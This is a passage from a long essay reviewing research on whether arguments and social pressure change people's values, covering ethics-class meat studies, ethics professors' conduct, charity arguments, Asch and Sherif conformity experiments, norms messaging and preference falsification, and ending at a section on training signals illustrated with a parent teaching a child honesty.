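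The detail about the sign counts against this reading. Phelps-Roper's friendship with a Jewish blogger gave her at least as much reason to put down the signs that attacked Jews, but she first gave up the sign he had argued against. Trust probably made her listen, and the argument probably determined which belief she gave up first. This relies on her own memory, which is open to the same doubts as other converts' accounts. Distrust made no difference in the laptop experiments, but that doesn't show trust was unimportant here, because participants risked nothing by accepting advice from a chatbot they thought was useless, while Phelps-Roper stood to lose her family.

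Phelps-Roper has lived differently for years and speaks publicly against what she used to preach, so her change was far deeper than any in the experiments. But it is hard to say how much her values changed. Abitbol appealed to the words of Jesus and to her love for her mother, both of which already mattered to her. Phelps-Roper says she had picketed out of concern for other people, because the church taught that warning sinners about hell was the kindest thing anyone could do for them. If that is right, she may have cared about strangers all along and changed her mind about what was good for them.

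## What studying philosophy does to opinions and conduct

Philosophy students spend months on arguments about how to live, far longer than people usually spend talking with a canvasser or a chatbot. They also hear objections, argue with classmates and write essays. If arguments change people's values, philosophy students are a good group in which to look for the effect.

A student who takes an ethics course could change in four ways. She could get better at reasoning, change her opinion on whether eating meat is wrong, change what she orders for lunch, or give animal suffering more weight in everything she does, which would be a change in her values. One of these changes doesn't necessarily lead to the others. A good lawyer can argue either side of a case without changing her mind, and many people who think eating meat is wrong still eat it.

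### Reasoning skill

American philosophy departments often advertise that their students do well on the GRE, a test for graduate school, and the LSAT, a test for law school. These scores are weak evidence that studying philosophy improves reasoning, because people who already reason well may be more likely to choose it. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, tried to separate the two explanations. They used surveys of 649,511 students, including 4,843 philosophy majors, at 804 American colleges. The students answered at the start of their first year and again at the end of their last.

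Philosophy attracts strong students. A student's odds of majoring in philosophy were 57% higher for each standard deviation increase in her score on the verbal part of the SAT, the usual test for college entry. In earlier work, Prinzing and Vazquez had asked students questions that invite a quick wrong answer. For example, if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? (The answer is 5 minutes.) Students in the first week of a philosophy course already did far better on these questions than the general population.

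The researchers therefore adjusted for earlier scores, in effect comparing students who had started college at the same level. Philosophy majors still scored 573 on the verbal part of the GRE, compared with 540 for everyone else. The effect size was 0.48, so of two students with the same SAT scores, the philosophy major would do better about 63 times in 100. The effect was 0.35 on the LSAT, and there was no difference on the mathematical part of the GRE. Philosophy ranked first of 57 majors on both the verbal GRE and the LSAT.

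The adjustment removes the effect of anything already reflected in a student's first scores, such as a good school or educated parents. It works less well for abilities that the first test doesn't measure. The SAT has no section on logical reasoning and the LSAT mostly tests it, so some philosophy majors may have been better at logic all along. The adjustment also can't remove differences that appear during college. Philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and students who have wanted to be lawyers for years may prepare harder for it. A commenter on *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, adds that a major would seem to improve its students if it attracted people who hadn't tried hard on the SAT but did on the GRE.

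Errors in the SAT scores are a smaller problem. Suppose philosophy majors really start 50 points ahead, and 90% of the variation in SAT scores reflects real ability. The adjustment would then remove 45 points of that lead and leave 5, well short of the 33-point estimate. Prinzing and Vazquez also tried a second method, which gave more weight to students whose background made their choice of major surprising, and the estimate was still about 30 points. So studying philosophy probably does improve verbal reasoning, though perhaps by less than these figures suggest.

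Later surveys also asked students to rate their own habits of mind, such as how often they support their opinions with a logical argument and how open they are to being challenged. Philosophy majors again ended slightly ahead, with effects of 0.24 and 0.21 on two scales. These results are weaker evidence, because philosophy students learn that they should welcome challenges and may answer as they think a philosopher should.

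None of these measures covers values. Someone with a high LSAT score can use her reasoning ability to examine whether she treats other people fairly, or to argue that she doesn't have to. All of these results are consistent with Haidt's view that people use reasoning mostly to defend what they already think.

### Moral opinions

Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, studied an introductory ethics course at Princeton. At the start and end of the semester, 137 students on the course rated how acceptable they found controversial practices, including eating meat, the death penalty, abortion and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. A comparison group of 62 students taking psychology but not ethics did the same. For each practice, the students also said how confident they were in their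 judgement, how far it rested on intuition or emotion, and how far on deliberation.

The researchers analysed 12 controversies. They measured how far each rating moved, regardless of direction, because a good course might move students either way. Random variation also counts as movement here, so the useful figure is the difference between the ethics students and the comparison group. The ethics students' ratings moved 0.26 points further on a seven-point scale. Their confidence rose by 0.34 points more and their reliance on deliberation by 0.58 more, while their reliance on intuition fell by 0.23 more.

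Students had also given their views on seat-belt laws and vaccine mandates, which the course was meant to cover but didn't for lack of time. Those views didn't change. This suggests that students responded to what they studied, not just to spending a semester among people who enjoy arguing.

Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. An increase in deliberation was associated with greater confidence, but not with change. Suppose two students both object to testing medicines on animals because it feels cruel. One learns to doubt that the feeling is a good guide, and without it she has little reason to keep her view. The other thinks hard about the question, finds several good arguments for what she already believed, and ends the semester more confident in it.

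Oktar and colleagues found the largest changes among students who had relied heavily on intuition and then almost stopped. This result fits neither of the simpler accounts of moral judgement. If deliberation drove change, the students who deliberated more should have changed more, and under Haidt's model, people with weak intuitions should change most easily.

The evidence that discounting intuition caused the changes is weak, however. On average, a student whose reliance on intuition fell by a whole point moved only 0.04 points further in her views. The change in views may also have caused the drop in reported reliance on intuition. A student who has come to think that she should give up meat, although she still finds nothing repellent about a steak, will naturally report that her view no longer rests on intuition. In an attempt to produce the effect, half of the ethics students spent part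 of their weekly discussions reflecting on how intuition can mislead people, but this made almost no difference to their answers.

Students also chose whether to take the ethics course. Those who took it and those who didn't started with similar moral views and scores on tests of open-mindedness, which makes large differences between the groups beforehand less likely. But a student may sign up because she has begun to doubt something, and these measures might not detect that. Because students weren't randomly assigned, we can't tell how much she would have changed without the course.

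Oktar and colleagues think the students were not copying their classmates, because on eating meat and buying luxuries, where views changed most, the students began by largely agreeing and ended up more divided. Following the majority should have made them more alike. The instructor kept his own views private and disagreed with some of the changes. A few admired students could still have drawn others away from the common view, as the most popular women at Bennington did.

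### What students buy for lunch

Students can change their ratings on a questionnaire without changing what they do, so a better test of an ethics class is whether it affects their behavior. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), by Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer, reports such a test with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Cokelet and Singer, who is well known for arguing against eating meat, expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

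About half of the discussion groups read an essay by James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify what farm animals suffer for it. They discussed it for fifty minutes and got a link to an optional short film with footage of factory farms. The other groups did the same with an essay by Singer about giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that it was unethical to eat factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of the others.

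The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus with their student cards. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff chosen to leave out most small snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% after the discussion of meat and stayed at 52% after the discussion of charity. Of the students with enough receipts to judge, only one seemed to have given up meat after the class, while many others ate a little less of it.

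There are two reasons to be cautious about the receipts. First, the researchers had planned to rely on a different measure, a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third of the students used theirs, and 10% of each group spent it on a meal without meat. With so few vouchers used, the study could have missed an effect of up to six percentage points, so the voucher result neither supports nor contradicts the receipts. Second, the receipts show the share of purchases that contained meat, and the rest included expensive coffees and bags of snacks as well as vegetarian meals. A student could therefore lower her share by buying more coffee, without eating less meat.

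*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023; first published online in 2021) is a follow-up that tested whether the film was responsible. This time all 730 students read and discussed Rachels, but only half of the groups watched the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film had no detectable effect on it.

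At the end of the class, students could also pledge anonymously to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In the groups that had watched the film, 36% of students made the pledge, compared with 41% in the other groups. This difference could be due to chance. In a later questionnaire, a third of all respondents said they had made the pledge and kept it.

The researchers had purchase records for only 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 students from outside the classes.

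| Group | Share of all purchases with meat | Share of purchases of $4.99 or more with meat |
|---|---|---|
| First study, charity discussion | 28% before, 29% after | 52% before, 52% after |
| First study, meat discussion | 28% before, 25% after | 52% before, 45% after |
| Follow-up, no lesson | 31% before, 30% after | 52% before, 53% after |
| Follow-up, reading and discussion | 30% before, 25% after | 50% before, 47% after |
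| Follow-up, reading, discussion and film | 30% before, 21% after | 51% before, 37% after |

Meat purchases fell most among students who saw the film. Going by the margins of error that Schwitzgebel and colleagues report, the film's extra effect could easily be due to chance across all purchases, but is just large enough among larger purchases that chance is an unlikely explanation. Reading and discussion without the film seem to have had some effect, but that result is barely statistically significant and disappears among larger purchases. Only about fifty students in each condition had records from both before and after the class, so a few who changed their habits for other reasons could account for much of the difference.

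The teachers' own diets don't seem to explain the results. In the first study, vegetarians led all the discussions about meat. In the follow-up, most of the teachers ate meat, and their students cut down on meat about as much as the vegetarians' students did.

Classmates may have mattered more, at least for the pledge. The share of students who made it ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teacher reported that a student had stood up and announced their intention to pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Conformity is a more obvious explanation for a decision made in a room with classmates than for what a student buys three weeks later, unless the student eats with the same people.

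The remaining explanation is the argument itself, but Rachels also gives readers facts about how farms treat animals. A student who had never thought about this might eat less meat because of the facts alone. An experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise, makes this plausible. Students in economics classes at Occidental College heard a talk of about 55 minutes on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. They heard no philosophical argument about animals, but the share of their lunches and dinners with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, roughly the size of the effect in the philosophy classes. To isolate the effect of the argument, researchers would have to give one group only the facts and another the facts with Rachels's reasoning.

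It is also unclear how long such changes last. In the first philosophy study, the effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the Occidental students as returning roughly to their old habits by the end of the year, but in a 2023 paper Jalil's team reported a reduction that lasted three years. The pandemic closed the Riverside dining halls before Schwitzgebel's team could collect longer records.

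The link between opinion and conduct was weak in both studies. In the first, the correlation between thinking it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat and buying meat was −0.13, so opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in what students bought. In the follow-up, some students agreed to eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month, but meat was still in 32% of their larger purchases, compared with 47% for everyone else. Some of the students who ate less meat may therefore have already thought that eating it was wrong, and the class may have prompted them to act on that opinion.

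### Ethics professors

If an hour of ethics affects what students buy, a career in ethics might affect conduct more. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments, all in the United States. They asked each professor's opinion of eight kinds of conduct, such as giving blood and keeping in touch with one's mother, and then asked about the professor's own behaviour.

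| Question | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at the last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Thinks it good to give blood regularly | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in the past year or so, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Thinks a typical professor should give to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
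| Share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

The ethicists had stricter opinions, but they didn't behave noticeably better. The researchers gave professors one point for each of seven kinds of good conduct, and the three groups averaged 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5.

Most of these answers are self-reports, and some are too flattering. Among professors who said they ate mammal meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before, though at most 14% should have. But this bias was about the same in all three groups, and measures that didn't rely on self-reports gave similar results. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students. Of those who received all three, ethicists answered 1.9 on average, other philosophers 1.8 and other professors 1.9. The researchers also offered half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing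 the survey. Ethicists responded at the same rate, 59%, with or without the offer.

Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, the ethicists behaved no better than the other professors on nearly all the issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where the ethicists had stricter opinions and reported eating less meat.

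The American figures weakly suggest the same exception. Some 27% of the ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, compared with 20% of the other philosophers and 13% of the other professors. Giving up meat is a much smaller sacrifice for a professor than giving away a tenth of her salary, and it comes with a label and a group of like-minded people, either of which might make it easier to act on an argument. But it is unclear here too which came first, because people who already care about animals may be drawn to ethics.

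*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2022), a Chinese version of the survey by Hou, Ding and Yu, found that ethicists ate mammal meat at 5.2 meals a week, compared with 6.6 for professors outside philosophy. Moral disapproval can hardly explain the gap, because only five of the 368 respondents, one of them an ethicist, thought that eating it regularly was bad. A different mix of men and women in the two groups could produce a gap of this size, since women in the American study ate about half as many meat meals as men. Only 8% of the professors contacted replied, and ethicists were nearly three times as likely to reply as the others, which makes any comparison between the groups doubtful.

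Schwitzgebel and Rust consider several explanations for why ethicists don't behave better than other people. Moral reflection may have no effect on conduct. It may have good and bad effects that cancel out, since an ethicist who doesn't feel like voting can use their training to argue that a single vote changes nothing. Ethicists may have started out worse than other people and reasoned their way up to average. Or they may think about ethics at work but no more than anyone else in daily life.

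The results from students, if they hold up, count against the first explanation. To reconcile them with the results from professors, Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that people may look to their peers to decide how well to behave. A class could then change students' behavior by changing their idea of what their classmates do, while professors would go on behaving like their colleagues. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested instead that ethicists changed when they were undergraduates and are now set in their ways. This would explain why ethicists don't keep improving, but they should still behave better than professors who never studied philosophy, unless the early change wore off.

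The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem. The survey had fewer than 200 people in each group, so the difference between the shares of ethicists and of professors outside philosophy who ate meat at dinner the previous night has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The students' meat purchases fell by three to nine points, depending on the study and the measure. The survey could easily miss a lasting effect of that size on professors. A career in ethics may therefore still make people slightly better, though the evidence rules out a large improvement.

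### Arguments for giving to charity

The students at Riverside who discussed charity were there mainly for comparison. They had read a version of Singer's drowning-child argument, which holds that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. Afterwards they were less inclined than the students who had discussed meat to say that they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries (d = 0.25). Schwitzgebel and colleagues think that the essay may have backfired or made students realise how much they would have to give up. But every student had one lesson or the other, so it is also possible that the charity essay had no effect and that discussing the suffering of animals made the other group feel worse about luxuries.

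Early experiments with real money suggested that people give in response to stories rather than reasons. In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then asked them to donate some of the money. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the facts seemed to weaken the effect of the story.

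Philosophical arguments did no better than statistics at first. The philosophers Christopher McVey, Joshua May and Eric Schwitzgebel gave some people an argument for donating and others a story about a girl who had been enslaved. People who read the story donated more than people who read an unrelated text, but people who read the argument did not.

Matthew Lindauer and colleagues, including Singer and Slovic, found in 2020 that a philosophical argument did increase donations. They began with the child in the pond, then argued that the feeling that distant children matter less isn't a good reason to ignore a child far away, because it reflects the circumstances of our ancestors, who evolved in small groups and could help only those nearby. The argument's effect did not differ significantly from that of a photograph and description of one child in need, and combining the two did not work significantly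 better than using either alone.

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for the most effective argument. Entries couldn't tell a story, describe real people or use vivid imagery. Lindauer and Singer won with an argument about trachoma, an infection that blinds many people in poor countries but costs little to prevent or treat. They asked readers to consider how much they would pay to save their own child's sight, and whether other people's children matter any less.

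When researchers later tested all 90 entries, people who had read one of them gave about $1 more of a $10 bonus, on average, than people who had read something unrelated. The earlier success therefore probably wasn't a fluke. But each person had only a one-in-ten chance of receiving the bonus, so promising an extra dollar cost ten cents on average, and nobody had been counting on the money. So the experiments don't show that an argument would persuade many people to set up a monthly payment from their salary.

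The earlier and later results may conflict partly because the effect is small. If a typical argument raises donations only slightly, small experiments will often miss the effect, and one that tests a single weak argument may find nothing. The arguments also differed. The winning entry describes a particular harm and a cheap way to prevent it, so the reader knows what her money would do. A reader told that she ought to give up luxuries in general would have to sacrifice much more, with less idea of what she would achieve.

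The winning argument also works much like Marius's question to his mother, since it starts from a child the reader already loves, so the same two explanations are possible. Readers may donate because they notice an inconsistency, or because imagining a daughter going blind gives them a strong new feeling. The argument produces both effects, so its success doesn't favour either explanation.

### Whether anyone's values changed

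None of these researchers surveyed students or professors about their values before and after they studied philosophy, so we don't know whether the students who bought less meat changed their values. The people who gave an extra dollar presumably cared about blind children before they read anything.

The best hint of a change in values comes from the American ethics professors, who held stricter views than professors outside philosophy on eating meat, donating blood and organs, and giving to charity. These issues all concern the welfare of others, so we would expect this result if the ethicists gave more weight to universalism. But on most of these issues, they behaved much like the other professors. They may have come to believe that people have stronger moral obligations without caring more about meeting them.

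## Whether social pressure changes values or only behaviour

In the Riverside ethics classes, far more students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat in some discussion groups than in others. If the difference came from their classmates, a student who saw others take the argument seriously may have concluded that it had merit. Or she may have pledged to fit in, without caring any more about animals than before.

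Psychologists have distinguished between informational and normative social influence since 1955. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, define informational influence as accepting what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what another person expects, usually to win approval or avoid ridicule. The two mostly occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can repeat her friends' opinions without believing them, or accept a fact from an opponent she has no wish to please.

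Researchers can tell whether people were convinced or only wanted acceptance by asking them again in private, or after the group has gone. If her classmates convinced the student, she should give the same answer on an unsigned form a month later, but she has no reason to if she only wanted to be accepted. Neither test is perfect, because a convinced student may change her answer after hearing a better argument, and one who wanted acceptance may keep hers because she has come to identify with the group, as in Kelman's scheme. Giving the same answer in both tests also doesn't prove that her values have changed, since she may only have learned something about farms.

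### Asch's lines

In early experiments, people readily changed their stated opinions after hearing what the majority thought. The psychologist Solomon Asch wondered whether they had changed their minds or only their answers. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a test in which the majority was plainly wrong. A college student sat with six to eight others, who were all secretly working for Asch. Each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer.

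People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a majority gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, while a few gave in nearly every time. A single opponent had little effect, three produced errors in 31.8% of answers, and larger majorities added little more. When one ally gave the right answer, students made only a quarter as many errors.

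Some of those who gave in told Asch they had decided the group was right. Others had not wanted to spoil his results, or had taken the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Hood and Sherif report in *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus* that most people who give in during such experiments later say they didn't see the lines as they had reported them. Nearly all of Asch's participants also said that independence was better than conformity, so many had just acted against a value they claimed to hold.

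Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with 101 students, varying how much each one had to fear from the others. Each student had 24 chances to follow a wrong majority.

| Situation | Average errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face, answering aloud | 7.1 |
| Behind partitions, answering by button | 5.9 |
| Behind partitions, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Behind partitions, after writing their own answer on a pad and then erasing it | 3.9 |
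| Behind partitions, after writing their own answer on unsigned paper | 1.4 |

The partitions made only a modest difference, which suggests that some students took the others' answers as evidence. But many did not realize their answers were anonymous, so they probably made some of the 5.9 errors to fit in.

The prize was a pair of theatre tickets for each member of the groups with the fewest errors, so every member had a reason to report what she saw. Yet the groups competing for it made twice as many errors as the groups without a prize, even though their members had been a team for less than an hour. Seven of the 15 students in the competing groups mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, and nobody in the groups without a prize did.

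### Lines and politics in Bern

Asch's result has held up well. *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, summarises a 1996 meta-analysis of 133 such experiments, which found that conformity had declined over the decades and was higher in collectivist cultures. In 2023, Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* reported a replication with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus. Five assistants gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds, and participants followed them 33% of the time. When participants were paid a franc for each correct answer, the figure fell to 25%. Some people had evidently gone along because accuracy didn't matter to them, but most of the effect remained when they were paid.

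The participants then answered yes or no to five political questions, again aloud and after hearing the assistants' answers. When the assistants said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the assistants said the opposite. Across the five questions, the gap averaged 38 percentage points.

That is far more than any conversation or essay in the persuasion experiments achieved, and the assistants gave no reasons. But nobody asked the participants again in private, so the gap may show only what people will say in a room full of strangers. Everyone also heard a group before answering, so we can't tell how much either group changed the answers people would have given alone. Franzen and Mader describe a small older study by Richard Crutchfield that also tested people alone. Of those people, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when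 it feels threatened, compared with 58% of people who had learned that others agreed.

Franzen and Mader also acknowledge that their questions were moderate and that participants may rarely have thought about them. Franzen and Wöhner followed up on this in *The Limits of Conformity*, a study of 201 Bern residents from outside the university. These residents conformed almost as much as students when the statements were fairly neutral, but less as the statements became more extreme. They also conformed more when the assistants dressed well and had prestigious jobs. Prestige could work through either kind of influence, since people may think a successful stranger knows more, or may care more about impressing him.

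It is hard to predict who will conform. Franzen and Mader tested whether intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and the Big Five traits predicted errors in judging the lines. Only openness to experience had a clear effect, with more open people conforming less. The need for approval made a small difference among women and none among men, which is odd if people conform mainly to be liked. The result for openness may not be reliable, because the questionnaire had only two questions for each trait. An earlier study of 102 women, who rated unfunny cartoons in public, found no link with openness but more conformity among agreeable and conscientious people.

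### Judgements that outlast the group

Few moral questions have a right answer as obvious as those in Solomon Asch's line-comparison experiments. Muzafer Sherif had earlier studied how groups judge something nobody can check. In a completely dark room, a still point of light seems to move. Sherif asked people how far it had moved, without telling them that it hadn't, and reported the results in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935).

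People judging alone each settled on a typical distance, from under half an inch to nearly ten inches. Four pairs judged alone first. Their judgements began between 2 and 7 inches apart, and after three sessions together they were less than an inch apart. Another four pairs started together, then judged alone on a different day, and still agreed to within an inch. Hood and Sherif cite later studies in which people kept such judgements for 28 days and even a year.

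Hood and Sherif removed nearly all the social pressure in their experiment. Each of 24 students waited in the dark while an unseen stranger estimated aloud how far a point of light seemed to move, then left. Students who had overheard estimates of 1 to 5 inches later gave a median estimate of 4.0 inches, and those who had overheard 6 to 10 inches gave 6.8. Only one student thought the stranger had judged accurately, and nearly all underestimated how closely their own answers matched his. Afterwards they described the movement much as they had reported it, so they seem to have believed what they said.

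Questions of value are more like Sherif's light than Asch's lines, because people can't settle them by looking. This supports the idea that people sincerely adopt the standards of those around them, especially if they first consider the question with others. Sherif's pairs who had first judged alone did not converge as closely as those who started together, and children usually learn their group's view of right and wrong before they have one of their own. But nobody's friendships, comfort or self-respect depended on how far the light seemed to move, so a person may accept a stranger's estimate of it and still resist when a group asks her to care less about her children.

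Even sincere agreement may fade as a group's membership changes. In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif had groups of four judge together how far the light moved, and replaced one member after every 30 judgements. Groups without planted members usually settled on 4 to 5 inches. In other groups, three planted members first gave estimates of around 12 or 18 inches, then left one by one. The first newcomer to join after the last plant left gave estimates within the plants' range 93% of the time in the 12-inch groups and 55% in the 18-inch groups. For the seventh newcomer after that, the figures were 25% and zero. There were only two groups of each kind, but the pattern suggests that a norm survives longer if it is close to what people would have settled on anyway.

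### Messages about what other people do

Social proof means taking what others do or think as evidence of what is right or sensible. Governments and businesses try to use it by telling people that most others already behave in the desired way. The best-known example is *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008), a study of towel reuse in an American hotel. When a bathroom sign asked guests to help save the environment, 35.1% reused a towel, compared with 44.1% when the sign said that almost 75% of guests reused theirs.

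Only the cleaner would see whether a hotel guest had reused a towel, so a desire for approval seems an unlikely motive. In a second experiment, the most effective sign for encouraging reuse referred to previous guests in the same room. Those guests are no better a guide to what is right than guests next door, so this result is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence. Goldstein and colleagues think people have learned to follow whatever is normal in their immediate surroundings.

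Replications have given mixed results. In *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, Bohner and Schlüter (2014) tested similar signs in two German hotels. Both kinds of sign worked better than no sign, but those describing other guests worked no better than those about the environment. Another study, of 132 guests at two alpine resorts, compared signs about the environment, the hotel's guests and the room's guests (Pacific Standard, *How Can Hotels Get People to Reuse Dirty Towels?*). The sign about the room's guests worked best, according to Discover's *Do those hotel towel reuse campaigns really work*.

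There is more evidence on health, and it is more discouraging. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomised trials with 85,759 participants, on topics such as diet, drinking, vaccination and doctors' prescriptions. The average effect was small (d = 0.14). But small trials reported large benefits suspiciously often, as we would expect if researchers and journals tend not to publish failures. Correcting for this reduced the average effect to 0.01, which is practically nothing.

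Researchers also disagree about whether it works to send people messages comparing them with others, such as telling a household that it uses more electricity than its neighbours. One meta-analysis of 79 trials with over 1.3 million participants found that such comparisons work. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals Evidence Against Social Comparison* disputes this. In workplace cafeterias, messages about other people's eating habits had no detectable effect on how many customers chose a meatless meal. Attempts to encourage greener habits without payment have generally produced small changes at best, with little sign that they last after the campaign ends.

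A sentence on a sign is a much weaker influence than six people in a room, so these failures don't contradict Asch. The messages may also have told people what they already knew. A message about other people can correct readers' beliefs only if those beliefs are wrong, and the University of Innsbruck's *Health Campaigns* notes that only ten of the health studies checked whether they were.

### When people misjudge what others think

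The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found that young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, greatly underestimated how many of their neighbours thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. They gathered 500 men in groups drawn from the same neighbourhoods and asked them anonymously whether they agreed with this. About 87% said yes, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of the others in their group had said so.

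The researchers then told half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. Too few wives had found work for the experiment to show an effect on employment.

The men's behaviour changed although most of them had supported women working from the start. They may have expected less disapproval from their neighbours, or taken the majority's view as reassurance that they were right. A researcher who had observed only how few of their wives worked before the change would have misjudged the men's views.

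The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck found a similar gap in Rwanda about a decade after the 1994 genocide, which hate radio had helped make possible. In her experiment, published in 2009, people in about a dozen communities met to listen to a radio soap opera for a year. Some heard a story about two fictional villages in conflict, with messages about prejudice and reconciliation, and others heard one about health.

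The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, including whether marriage between groups helps bring peace. But they were more likely than those who heard the health programme to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to say they would advise their children to marry only within their own group. Their behaviour changed too. At the end, each community received a stereo and a set of cassettes to share. The communities that had heard the health programme mostly left these with a local official, while those that had heard the drama discussed what to do with them more and tended to manage them together.

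Paluck concludes that the drama changed people's sense of what their community accepts. Norms and values are hard to separate here, because what a mother tells her children about marriage may be a good sign of her own values. The study also covered few communities. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must change their convictions before they change how they treat one another.

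People can also hide their views on purpose. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he uses it to explain why revolutions take nearly everyone by surprise. Imagine ten people who all dislike their government. One will protest even if nobody else does. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth needs three, the fifth four, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never join. Only one person protests, so the government looks secure.

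If the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only one companion, she joins the first. Two protesters are enough for the third person to join, the third brings in the fourth, and soon nine people are in the street. Their opinion of the government has not changed since the day before. Kuran thinks something like this happened in Eastern Europe in 1989, when governments that had filled the squares with loyal crowds for forty years fell within months.

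Kuran's theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because opinions are hard to measure while people have reason to hide them. Even afterwards, people may exaggerate how much they had hated the old government, since that has become the safe thing to say.

### Whether long practice turns into a value

A defender of social pressure could reply that these studies end too soon to detect later changes in values. A boy who says "thank you" only because his father is watching may be a grateful man at forty. People infer who they are from what they do, meet others who live the same way, and forget that they ever had a choice.

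Some experiments suggest that acting against a view can change it. In 1959 Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a very dull task had been enjoyable. Students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger thought people feel uncomfortable when they act against their views, and that $20 was a good enough excuse for the lie that students didn't need to change their view of the task. If he was right, heavy pressure should change values least, because it gives people the best excuse for going along.

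That explanation is now in doubt. In a replication by dozens of laboratories, published in 2024, students wrote essays in favour of a policy they opposed. Their attitudes shifted towards the policy, but stressing that they were free to refuse did not increase the shift. Acting against an opinion therefore seems to change it a little, at least for an hour, but the reason is unclear. The students may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments.

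The division of Germany provides evidence from a much longer period. In a 2007 study, the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that, years after reunification, East Germans were still more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for the sick, the old and the unemployed. The difference was greater among older people, who had lived longer under communism. Nobody was punishing dissent by then, so East Germans were not just complying. But they had also been exposed to communist schooling and propaganda, so long practice may not have been the cause. Later research has found that the two regions differed before the division, for example in how many people worked in industry and voted for left-wing parties.

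Kuran suggests another way that pretence can lead to conviction. If everyone hides an objection out of fear, children grow up without hearing it, and it may never occur to them. Parents could then keep their old values all their lives while their public behaviour shapes the values of the next generation. The account would also explain why the Bennington women kept their liberal views more easily when their husbands and friends voiced the same views.

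The Soviet Union discouraged religion for about seventy years, which should have been long enough for any of these processes to work. Surveys analysed by the Pew Research Center show that the share of Russians calling themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008. Either many people had kept a private attachment to the church, or a new pressure to be Orthodox had replaced the old pressure not to be. The share who attended services at least once a month rose only from 2% to 7%. Many people began calling themselves Orthodox once it was safe or even useful, but most did not start attending services regularly, which few of them had grown up doing.

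## How well arguments and approval work as training signals

Soviet schools taught children arguments against religion, and the authorities made life easier for people who kept away from church. Parents use gentler versions of these methods when they explain why lying is wrong and show they are pleased when a child tells the truth. Both methods are training signals, but a child can learn from them to behave honestly without coming to value honesty.

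### What a signal must do to teach a value

Suppose a mother wants her six-year-old daughter, Nina, to value honesty. Her signals have to meet four conditions:

1. They must reach something that already motivates Nina. Praise from an aunt she dislikes will have little effect.
2. They must strengthen the motive her mother has in mind, a concern for the truth, and not just the display of it.
3. They must favour honesty each time, or they will partly cancel out.
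4. They must come often enough to compete with everything else Nina learns from, including the biscuits she keeps when she lies.

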